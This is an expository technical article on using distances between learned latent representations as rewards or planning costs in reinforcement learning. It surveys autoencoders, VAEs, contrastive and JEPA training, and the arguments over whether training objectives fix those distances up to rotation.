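# Distances in learned latent spaces as rewards: what fixes them and what they measure

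## How a distance between learned representations becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect larger rewards. If a robot should slide a puck to the edge of a table, a programmer can write a formula for the distance between puck and edge, provided that an instrument reports where the puck is. The user can instead supply a photograph of the puck at the edge and use a latent-distance reward, which needs neither the formula nor the instrument. A trained neural network, the encoder, turns the photograph and the current camera image into vectors called latents, and the reward is higher the closer together the two latents are. The space of all vectors that an encoder produces is its latent space, and the distance between two latents is a latent distance.

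The latent space, however, is learned by training a model for some other purpose, such as reproducing images or predicting the next video frame. This training may not determine how far apart two latents should be.

### Goal images, and why pixels measure badly

The main argument for using images as goals is that they are general. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue that when a designer does not know the tasks in advance, the general-purpose choice is to let any observation serve as a goal. A list of object coordinates changes length with the number of objects on the table, whereas an image always has the same number of pixels. The user also only has to arrange the scene once and take a picture.

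The obvious reward would then compare the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel. Suppose a dark puck covers 100 pixels of a white table and the robot's arm covers 3,000. Until the puck overlaps its target spot, it accounts for about 200 differing pixels (100 where it is and 100 where it should be), whether it is two centimetres from the target or fifty. Pushing it closer therefore earns no reward until it reaches the edge of that spot. An arm that is out of position can account for up to 6,000 differing pixels, so the agent gains far more by matching the arm's pose in the goal image than by touching the puck. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives this dominance of large objects as the reason latent world models measure distance in a learned space. Nair and colleagues object more generally that similar arrangements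 of the world can look extremely different as images.

None of this makes pixel distance defective as mathematics. A metric is a rule $d$ that assigns a number to any two points under three conditions: $d(x,y)$ is never negative, and is zero only when $x=y$; $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$; and a detour never shortens the way, $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates,

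$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2},$$

meets all three, for pixels as for anything else. The definition contains no requirement that small distances mean similar situations. Latent distance even falls slightly short of it as a measure between images, since an encoder may map two different images to the same latent and so put them at distance zero. Often this is welcome, for instance when the images differ only in camera noise.

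### Four ways to train an encoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $e$ that compresses an image to a short vector and a decoder $h$ that tries to rebuild the image from that vector. *Representation Learning*, a review of 2012 (*Representation Learning* (2012)), describes the training as a search for the parameters with the lowest reconstruction error, and warns that something must keep the network from simply copying its input. A latent with far fewer numbers than the image does this job. The usual loss, in the form that *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) gives, is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, summed over the training set:

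$$\sum_i \|s_i - h(e(s_i))\|^2.$$

The norm in this formula is pixel distance. It is no longer in the reward, but it still determines, through the training loss, which details the latent encodes. No term in the loss compares the latents of two different images.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds noise. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each image, and the decoder has to work from a random draw out of that Gaussian distribution. The loss has two parts, a reconstruction term and a penalty on encodings that depart from a fixed "prior", usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one:

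$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid s)}\big[\log p(s\mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over latents, $p(s\mid z)$ the decoder's over images, $p(z)$ the prior, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The weight $\beta$ is one in the original version, and with other values the model is often called a β-VAE. Because the decoder works from noisy draws, images that look different need latents further apart than the noise, while the penalty discourages the encoder from spreading them without limit. Distances between latents therefore have some indirect connection to the loss.

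Contrastive training drops the decoder. The encoder sees an anchor image $x$, a "positive" $y_0$ that belongs with it, and negatives $y_1,\dots,y_K$ drawn at random. The loss is small when the anchor's latent resembles the positive's more than it resembles the others. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) states the most common version, InfoNCE, as the average over such draws of

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e(x),e(y_0))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e(x),e(y_i))/\tau\big)},$$

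where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. What counts as belonging together is the designer's decision. The positive may be an altered copy of the anchor image, or, as in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), a later observation from the same sequence. This loss does act on relations between latents, but on angles. For latents of length one that makes no difference to the ranking, since their squared Euclidean distance equals two minus twice the cosine. For latents of unequal length, angle and distance can disagree.

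A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder either and needs no negatives. It learns, in the description of *DSReg* (2026), by predicting the latent of one observation from the latent of a related one. Taken alone, this objective has a useless solution, known as collapse: an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, avoid it by computing the targets with a slowly moving average of the encoder's own weights and by blocking the training signal from flowing through the targets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, add a regularizer instead, and minimize

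$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

in which $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the prediction made from the latent and the action at time $t$, and $z_{t+1}$ is the latent of the frame that really followed. SIGReg projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto random directions, 1,024 of them by default, and measures along each how far the values depart from a standard Gaussian. A collapsed encoder scores terribly on this test. So, it should be said, does one that squeezes some directions and stretches others.

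### The distance as a reward

The reward itself took its familiar form in the 2018 work of Nair and colleagues, whose system has the short name RIG, for reinforcement learning with imagined goals. A simulated or real robot arm first moves at random before a camera. The researchers train a β-VAE on the resulting images (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks, 100 for the simplest) and take the mean that the encoder outputs as the latent $e(s)$, where $s$ is the current image. With $g$ for the goal image, the reward is

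$$r(s,g) = -\|e(s)-e(g)\|.$$

The reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the current and goal latents coincide. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy, which maps these two latents to an action, to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted less. Because the policy works entirely in latent space, RIG can practice without a photograph of the goal by drawing a random latent from the prior and using that as the goal. It also reuses recorded steps by swapping in a different goal and recomputing the reward, which takes one subtraction and one norm. Nair and colleagues use the puck's true position only after training, to check how far the puck ended up from its target.

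Nair and colleagues also derive a weighted alternative to Euclidean distance, the Mahalanobis distance, which weights each latent direction in proportion to the encoder's precision along it. Making this distance small roughly amounts to making the goal latent probable under the encoder's distribution for the current image. Equal weights nevertheless worked better in their experiments, and they suspected that very small encoder variances had made the weighted rewards extremely large in magnitude. The most influential formula in this literature therefore uses Euclidean distance because it gave better learning curves, although the probabilistic argument favoured the Mahalanobis distance.

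Later systems kept the reward but changed where the goal comes from. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020), one policy turns a written instruction into a goal latent and another pursues it under the RIG reward. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts from a sentence such as "open the drawer" and uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to compare pairs of images from the agent's own experience. A rating system borrowed from chess combines the results, and every 5,000 steps the highest-rated image becomes the goal. The reward is again the negative Euclidean distance in a VAE's latent space. In GoalLadder, as in RIG, the encoder keeps training while the agent learns, so the distances change and the algorithm has to recompute old rewards.

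### The distance as a planner's cost

An agent can use latent distance without training a policy by planning with a latent world model. Such a model has an encoder and a predictor that maps a latent and an action to the next latent. The agent tries out action sequences inside the model and carries out the one whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, froze an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and trained only the predictor. Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and fitted a predictor to under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. LeWorldModel trains the encoder and predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards. The model is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters, and it encodes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, about 150,000 numbers, as a latent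 of 192 numbers.

In LeWorldModel the cost of an action sequence is

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2,$$

the squared Euclidean distance between the goal latent $z_g$ and the latent $\hat z_H$ that the model predicts for the end of the sequence, $H$ steps ahead. States along the way do not enter into it. DINO-WM has the same cost. V-JEPA 2 replaces it with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. In each of these systems the norm in the planning cost matches the norm in the prediction loss, which is natural enough, but the choice can matter. If one candidate differs from the goal latent by (3, 3) and another by (0, 5), the first is nearer in Euclidean terms (4.2 against 5) and the second is nearer in L1 (5 against 6).

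All three search for a low-cost sequence with the cross-entropy method, which samples repeatedly. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, the planner draws 300 candidate sequences from a Gaussian, each five model steps long (25 time steps of the environment, since one model step covers five). The predictor rolls each candidate forward to its final latent, and the planner computes the cost. The planner then resets the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the 30 candidates with the lowest cost and draws again. After at most 30 rounds in Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, or 10 in the other tasks, the mean of the last Gaussian becomes the plan. The agent executes it, then plans again from the new camera image.

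A single plan in Push-T can thus involve 9,000 candidates, and the goal affects the choice among them only through the cost. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) stresses that latent distance alone decides the ranking. Because selection depends only on the order of the costs, squared distance works even though it violates the detour condition for a metric, since squaring never changes which of two distances is smaller. But if a sequence that leaves the block askew ends at a smaller latent distance from the goal than one that places it correctly, the search moves toward the askew one, and a more accurate predictor will not help. You and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a latent nearer to the goal latent belongs to a state nearer to the goal in the environment. In LeWorldModel, they find this true only close to the goal.

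### What training would have to settle

An encoder that keeps all the relevant information may still get the distances wrong. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), for example, applies LeWorldModel's planning cost to a model built from invertible maps. Such maps lose no information, but invertibility does not determine which differences between observations dominate the Euclidean distance. The position of the puck can be fully present in a latent and still contribute almost nothing to the sum of squares.

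The missing property is called identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely, or uniquely up to a stated class of changes. Researchers mostly study the identifiability of the hidden variables that generated the observations, such as the puck's coordinates; *DSReg* aims to recover each of them up to relabelling and sign. Whether distances are identifiable depends on which changes are allowed. Rotating the whole latent space changes the coordinates but preserves Euclidean distances, whereas stretching it along one axis changes distances too. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) therefore proposes to identify the distances between latents directly and leave the coordinates undetermined. Its motivating example is a model of gene-activity data whose pairwise Euclidean distances changed significantly between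 training runs. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) describes identifiability as a joint property of the process that generates the data and the learner's objective, so the same loss may fix distances in one environment but not in another.

A planner of the kind above needs only the order of the distances, not identifiable distances, so it is enough for training to determine which of two states is closer to the goal. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that training by prediction alone can leave this order undetermined. Something added to prediction must then determine it, whether a regularizer, a decoder, the time it takes to get from one state to another, a choice of image alterations to ignore, or information about the task itself.

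## The case that latent distance is arbitrary

Every encoder is trained with a decoder, a predictor, or a second encoder whose latents the loss compares with its own. A reparametrization is an invertible change of latent coordinates that the rest of the model can compensate for, so that the training loss stays the same. Researchers who regard latent distance as arbitrary point to reparametrizations that change the distances. The loss determines which reparametrizations exist.

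### What each loss leaves open

A plain autoencoder allows the most. Take any invertible map $T$ from the latent space to itself, apply it after the encoder $e$, and apply its inverse before the decoder $h$. The reconstruction of an image $s$ is then

$$h\big(T^{-1}(T(e(s)))\big)=h(e(s)),$$

the same pixels as before. In two or more dimensions, some smooth invertible map carries any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. So however one chooses to rearrange the latents of the training images, some autoencoder has that arrangement and exactly the same training loss. Real networks cannot represent every $T$, and training may reach some solutions more readily than others, but nothing in the loss ranks them.

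A contrastive critic is a score trained to tell true pairs from random ones. In a common form it has two encoders, $\phi$ for the current observation and $\psi$ for the goal, and the score is the inner product $\phi(x)^\top\psi(y)$. Replace $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and $\psi$ with $A^{-\top}\psi$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $A^{-\top}$ the inverse of its transpose:

$$(A\phi(x))^\top(A^{-\top}\psi(y))=\phi(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top}\psi(y)=\phi(x)^\top\psi(y).$$

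Replacing $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and $\psi$ with $A^{-\top}\psi$ changes no score, so it changes no loss computed from the scores. With $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, differences between the $\phi$ latents double along the first axis, while those between the $\psi$ latents halve. If one network serves as both encoders, the two replacements must be the same. Then $A=A^{-\top}$, which means $A^\top A=I$ and $A$ is a rotation (counting reflections as rotations). Cosine-based losses such as InfoNCE ignore length, so multiplying each image's latent by its own positive number doesn't affect them. This preserves angles but changes Euclidean distances between the unnormalized latents.

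*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) replaces a JEPA's encoder $e$ with $Ae$ and its predictor $m$ with $A\,m(A^{-1}z)$, where $A$ is an invertible linear map. The new predictor undoes the change, predicts in the old coordinates and applies the change again, so its error vector is $A$ times the old one. An error of zero therefore stays zero for every such $A$. A small error stays small unless $A$ stretches a great deal, and only rotations always preserve the squared error exactly. Shrinking all latent vectors to a tenth of their length cuts the loss to a hundredth, so training can collapse the latent space unless another loss term or training device prevents it. *Social-JEPA* states the result for linear maps and accordingly fits a linear map between two encoders before comparing distances in their latent spaces. When prediction is perfect, however, the same substitution works for any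 invertible map.

### Two exact world models that disagree

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling use the linear freedom to prove that prediction cannot determine which goal is closer. They define a latent world model as exact if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$m(e(s),a)=e(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. (States stand in for the images of them, and the environment is deterministic.) Now let $e_A=Ae$ and $m_A(z,a)=A\,m(A^{-1}z,a)$. Then

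$$m_A(e_A(s),a)=A\,m(A^{-1}Ae(s),a)=A\,m(e(s),a)=A\,e(s')=e_A(s').$$

The new model is exact too. It also predicts whole sequences exactly, because each correct latent is the right input for the next step.

Let $u=e(g_1)-e(s)$ and $v=e(g_2)-e(s)$ be the displacements from the current latent to those of two goals, and suppose they are linearly independent. Then some invertible matrix $B$ sends $u$ to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and $v$ to $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$. We can choose $A$ to apply $B$ and then stretch the first axis by a factor $R>1$, which puts the first goal at distance $R$ and the second at distance 1. If $A$ stretches the second axis instead, the distances are 1 and $R$. Both models are exact, but they rank the goals in opposite orders, and $R$ can be arbitrarily large.

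For example, suppose the displacements to two goals are $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The first goal is nearer, at a distance of 3 against 4. Stretching the latent space by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ changes the displacements to $(6,0)$ and $(0,4)$, so the second goal is now nearer, at 4 against 6. If pushing a puck to the right adds $(1,0)$ to the latent in the original model, it adds $(2,0)$ in the stretched model. The new predictor predicts this correctly because it halves the first coordinate, applies the old predictor, and doubles the first coordinate of the result.

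The theorem compares two goals from one state, whereas a planner compares several possible end states with one goal. The same algebra applies because Euclidean distance is symmetric. Let $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ be the displacements from the goal latent to the predicted ends of two plans. LeWorldModel's planning cost, the squared distance, is 9 for the first plan and 16 for the second in the original coordinates, and 36 and 16 in the stretched ones. The planner would choose the first plan with the original encoder and the second with the stretched one, although both models predict the outcomes of both plans perfectly.

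How much a linear map $A$ can reorder distances depends on how unequally it stretches vectors in different directions. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest factors by which $A$ lengthens any vector. Every distance changes by a factor between these two, so $A$ cannot reverse the order of two distances if the larger is more than $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ times the smaller. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ this ratio is 2, so the map can reverse the order of distances 3 and 4 but not 3 and 7, which at worst become 6 and 7. The theorem has no such limit, because exact prediction alone does not bound the ratio. A training procedure that kept the ratio close to one would preserve the order of all distances except those that are nearly equal.

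Sommer and Schilling claim that predictive accuracy cannot show whether latent distance is a good planning objective, but they do not conclude that it is a poor one.

### Why a Gaussian prior does not settle it

The VAE's penalty for departing from its prior rules out the stretch just used, because $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ would give standard Gaussian latents a variance of 4 along the first axis. The penalty does not rule out invertible maps $T$ that preserve the prior, meaning that $T(z)$ has the prior distribution whenever $z$ does. Suppose the encoder's random draws pass through such a $T$ and the decoder first applies $T^{-1}$. The reconstruction term stays the same, as in the plain autoencoder. The penalty also stays the same, because applying the same invertible map to two distributions does not change the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between them, and $T$ maps the prior to itself.

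Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any prior with independent coordinates, in two or more dimensions, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A model with the original latents and a model with the transformed ones assign the same probabilities to images, so no amount of image data is enough to distinguish them. The theorem concerns disentanglement, the hope that each coordinate will capture one underlying factor, such as an object's position or colour.

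The theorem does not by itself show that latent distances are arbitrary. With a Gaussian prior and two latent dimensions, a rotation by 45 degrees meets all the theorem's conditions. Each new coordinate mixes both old ones, so disentanglement is lost, but every Euclidean distance is unchanged. Showing that distances are also arbitrary requires a map that preserves the Gaussian and is not a rotation of the whole space.

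Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, supplied one. It turns each point about the origin by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the origin, so that the plane swirls. A standard Gaussian has the same density all the way round any circle centred on the origin, and the swirl only slides each circle along itself, so the distribution does not change. The map is invertible, since one can turn every circle back. Hauberg uses the angle $\sin(\pi\|z\|)$. With the variant $\pi\|z\|$ the arithmetic is easier:

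| Point | Distance from origin | Angle | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | π | (−1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2π | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | π | (1, 0) |

Before the swirl, the second point is at distance 1 from the first and the third is at distance 2. Afterwards the second is at distance 3 and the third is still at distance 2, so the third is now the nearest neighbour of the first. If the first point is the goal, the latent-distance reward is now higher at the third point than at the second. The angle $\pi\|z\|^2$ moves these three points to the same places and avoids the kink that $\|z\|$ has at the origin. In more than two dimensions, one can swirl within a single plane, by an angle that depends on the distance from the origin in the full space.

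Hauberg concludes that in a VAE "distances between points are effectively arbitrary". *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors* (2020) also attributes the limited meaning of Euclidean latent distances to a lack of identifiability. A regularizer that only tests whether the latents look Gaussian, as LeWorldModel's does, cannot rule out the same swirl if prediction is perfect and the predictor can compensate for the swirl. Objectives that leave only a rotation undetermined therefore need further conditions on the data.

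Latent distance is arbitrary partly because the decoder is flexible. A deep decoder can absorb smooth invertible maps of the latent space in general. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* contrasts deep models with probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), in which the decoder is a matrix and the prior is Gaussian. A matrix cannot undo a swirl, so the only remaining ambiguity is rotation, which leaves Euclidean distances identifiable. The same work argues that Euclidean distances can be identifiable only if the decoded images form a surface without curvature, like a flat or rolled-up sheet of paper. But the proof equates Euclidean latent distance with distance along that surface, so it does not rule out an objective that fixes Euclidean distance in another way.

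### What a real VAE adds

Two VAEs related by a swirl have the same likelihood, meaning that they assign the same probability to the images. But training minimizes a bound on the negative log-likelihood, and it almost always restricts the encoder's distribution to a diagonal Gaussian, one whose coordinates are independent. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that this restriction, together with random sampling from the encoder's distribution, pushes the decoder toward local orthogonality: small steps along different latent axes change the image in perpendicular directions. The resulting axes are similar to those PCA would find. In practice, training therefore breaks the rotational symmetry that the Gaussian prior seemed to guarantee.

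*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) isolates the effect in a linear model by rotating weights that maximize the likelihood. The likelihood stays constant, but the training bound matches it only at angles where the true distribution of latents given an image has uncorrelated coordinates. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) gives the exact condition: the full symmetry holds only if that distribution is Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance. If all the variances differ, the only remaining symmetries are relabeling and flipping the axes.

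The restriction matters a good deal for interpreting single coordinates but not for latent distance, because all the rotated versions it selects among have identical distances. The weight $\beta$ in the loss also does little to fix distances. According to *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), the β-VAE objective with this prior is invariant to rotations apart from such restrictions on the encoder, and the effect of $\beta$ on the prior amounts to scaling the latent space by $1/\sqrt\beta$. Scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor and does not change their order.

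However, the diagonal restriction does matter for the swirl. If the encoder's distribution for one image is a small round cloud some way from the origin, the swirl turns the cloud's outer edge further than its inner edge. This shears the cloud and generally correlates its coordinates, so a diagonal Gaussian cannot match it. A swirled VAE therefore has the same likelihood but usually a higher value of the loss that training minimizes. Hauberg's argument holds fully for the likelihood but is weaker for the loss of a standard VAE. Hauberg allows for this, attributing useful results from Euclidean latent distance to either luck or unspecified aspects of the model.

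Locatello and colleagues similarly note that their theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to one solution rather than to equally good alternatives. Neither possibility guarantees disentanglement. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, random seeds and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did.

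### What survives a change of coordinates

The losses differ in how much they leave open, and so in what a user can still rely on.

| Change of latent coordinates | Distances | Order of distances | Ratios along a line | Nearest neighbours | Convergence to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Uniform scaling | all multiplied by one factor | kept | kept | kept | kept |
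| Invertible linear map | can change | can change | kept | can change | kept |
| Smooth invertible map | can change | can change | can change | can change | kept |

A reward or planning cost that depends only on order is unaffected in the first two rows. The third column concerns points on one straight line. A latent a third of the way from the start to the goal is still a third of the way along after any linear map, so the ranking of candidates on a single line through the goal does not change. A planner's candidates rarely all lie on such a line.

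A change of coordinates can reorder even small distances. Near any given point a smooth map acts almost like a linear one, and displacements of $(0.03,0)$ and $(0,0.04)$ swap rank under $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ just as $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ did. Under the change in every row, latents that converge to the goal latent still do so, and the distance is zero exactly when it was zero before. A plan that reaches the goal exactly is therefore optimal in every row. The rankings of near misses and partial progress can differ between rows, and those are what the distance was supposed to measure.

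### The dispute over cosine similarity

Unequal stretching changes angles as well as distances, so comparing directions instead doesn't avoid the problem. For example, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, with cosine 0, but $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ maps them to $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, whose cosine is 0.6.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender systems. Let $X$ be a table recording which users chose which items. The model approximates it by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $XA$ are latents for users, the rows of $B$ are latents for items, and their inner products are the predictions. The model is linear, so one can solve it exactly. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives, in which $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries of a matrix:

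$$\|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2,$$

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\big(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big).$$

In the upper objective, $A$ and $B$ appear only through their product, so replacing them with $AD$ and $BD^{-1}$, for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The contrastive critic has the same kind of invariance, but here it is limited to rescaling each axis. Cosine similarities between items do depend on $D$. When the latents have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes all item latents perpendicular, so any two different items have a cosine similarity of zero. Another choice makes the similarities between users equal to those computed from the raw table, so training contributes nothing to them.

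The lower objective penalizes the two sets of latents separately. Stretching one set along an axis and shrinking the other now changes the penalty, which is smallest at a single balance between them. The solution is therefore unique up to rotation, and the regularizer determines the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best similarities for any practical purpose. They also report that the upper objective, which is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training, tends to predict unseen data better, even though it leaves the cosines arbitrary.

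To see the effect on data where the right answer was known, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and learned 50-dimensional latents. Three rescalings of one solution to the upper objective, none of them extreme, gave very different item similarities. They expect the problem to be as bad or worse in deep networks, since different layers may be regularized differently, but their derivations cover only linear models.

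Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. Bouhsine attributes the problem to training with unrestricted inner products and then measuring angles. If every item latent must have length one during training, the optimizer cannot stretch the latents by $D^{-1}$, because that would push some of them off the unit sphere. Normalizing after training does not help, because the stretch has already changed the latents' directions.

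The conclusion is nearly right, but the proof has a gap. For a latent $b$ of length one to keep that length, the quantities $(d_i^{-2}-1)b_i^2$ must sum to zero over the coordinates $i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $D$. Bouhsine infers that each quantity must be zero, but positive and negative ones can cancel. For example, stretching two items at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ by $D^{-1}=\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{1.5},\sqrt{0.5})$ leaves both at length one but changes their cosine from 0 to −0.5. This stretch preserves length only for latents whose two coordinates are equal in size, so adding one item in any other direction rules it out. With enough items in varied directions, as a real catalogue would normally have, the length constraint excludes every linear change except rotations.

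So Bouhsine answers the objection that the similarities are arbitrary for models that normalize during training, as many contrastive models do. Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bouhsine's reply does not help with latents from an existing model trained on unrestricted inner products. It also does not show that the similarities, once unique, measure anything a user cares about, which for an agent would be progress toward the goal.

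It also does not extend to every model with latents of length one. The constraint removes $D$ because the loss compares latents with one another through inner products. A JEPA's prediction loss compares each latent only with the prediction of it. If a JEPA's latents lie on a sphere, a map that turns each circle of latitude by a different angle keeps every length at one but changes distances between points at different latitudes. A perfect predictor can compensate for this twist, as it did for the stretch.

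## The case that the training objective can fix distances up to rotation

The latent space can be stretched or swirled without raising the loss only if the loss does not depend on the distortion or another part of the model undoes it. Researchers who think that training can fix latent distances look for losses that rule out both cases. Such a loss pulls the latents of paired observations together while keeping the latents as a whole spread out. If the environment produces these pairs regularly enough, the encoders with the lowest loss differ only by a rotation, so they agree on every Euclidean distance.

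### Contrastive training on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a result of this kind for InfoNCE. They suppose that an unknown map $g$ turns a hidden vector $z$, which describes the state of the environment, into an observation $x=g(z)$. Let $h(z)=e(g(z))$ be the latent that the encoder assigns to that state. If $h(z)=cQz$, with $Q$ a rotation and $c$ a constant, latent distances equal distances between hidden states up to one common factor. The proof needs the following conditions:

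- The hidden vectors lie on the unit sphere, with equal density everywhere.
- The partner $\tilde z$ of a hidden vector $z$ has a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa z^\top\tilde z)$, known as a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is a round bump centred on $z$, equally wide wherever $z$ lies.
- No two hidden vectors produce the same observation, and $h$ is differentiable.
- The latents also lie on a sphere, and the encoder is flexible enough to reproduce the true distribution of partners.
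- Training reaches the minimum of the loss, with infinitely many negatives.

With that many negatives, InfoNCE equals, up to constants, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and a model distribution proportional to $\exp(h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau)$. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the two distributions are equal. Both are exponentials of an inner product, so $h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)$ must then be the same constant multiple of $z^\top\tilde z$ for every pair. A map that preserves all inner products up to one factor is a rotation with a uniform scaling.

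If the hidden vectors fill a box or another convex body instead, the stated guarantee holds only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), which may stretch one axis more than another. An intermediate step of the proof shows that distances are preserved, but only in a metric that must be the same in the loss and the environment.

In simulations with ten-dimensional hidden vectors, Zimmermann and colleagues fitted a linear map between latents and hidden vectors and reported $R^2$, the share of variance that the fit explains. It was 99.4% when the assumptions held and at least 98% when the researchers used the wrong distribution of partners, an uneven distribution of hidden vectors, or an unbounded space. A high $R^2$ doesn't by itself show that distances are preserved, because a linear map fits a stretched copy of the hidden space as well as a rotated one. The scores support the claim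 about distances when hidden vectors and latents both lie on spheres, because a linear map between them then has to be a rotation (apart from scale), but they don't support it in unbounded spaces. Recovery dropped sharply once the hidden vectors as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the partners of a single one, since true partners then look no more alike than random negatives.

### A Gaussian world

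In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove the corresponding result for a JEPA. The hidden state consists of $N$ independent numbers, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and its partner is

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two. Each variable drifts toward the centre and receives a random push, and the two effects balance so that its variance stays at one. As before, an unknown map turns hidden states into observations.

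The training method, LeJEPA, has no predictor. It minimizes

$$\mathcal L(h)=\mathbb E\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N).$$

SIGReg, the regularizer that LeWorldModel also uses, enforces the constraint only approximately in practice. The theorem assumes that the constraint holds exactly and that the latent has as many coordinates as the hidden state. Under these assumptions, the loss is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and an encoder reaches this minimum if and only if $h(z)=Qz$ for a rotation $Q$.

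To see why, note that every latent coordinate has variance one. The squared difference between its values in the two views therefore averages two minus twice their correlation, and minimizing the loss means maximizing that correlation. Any well-behaved function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$ and are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging over the noise multiplies the polynomial of degree $d$ by $\rho^d$. For degree two, one can check this directly:

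$$\mathbb E[z'^2-1\mid z]=\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1).$$

If a share $w_d$ of a coordinate's variance comes from terms of degree $d$, its correlation across the two views is

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\;\le\;\rho,$$

with equality only if $w_1=1$, so that the coordinate is linear in the hidden state. With $\rho=0.95$, for example, a linear coordinate contributes $2(1-0.95)=0.1$ to the loss. A coordinate with 10% of its variance in quadratic terms has a correlation of about 0.945 and contributes 0.1095, nearly a tenth more.

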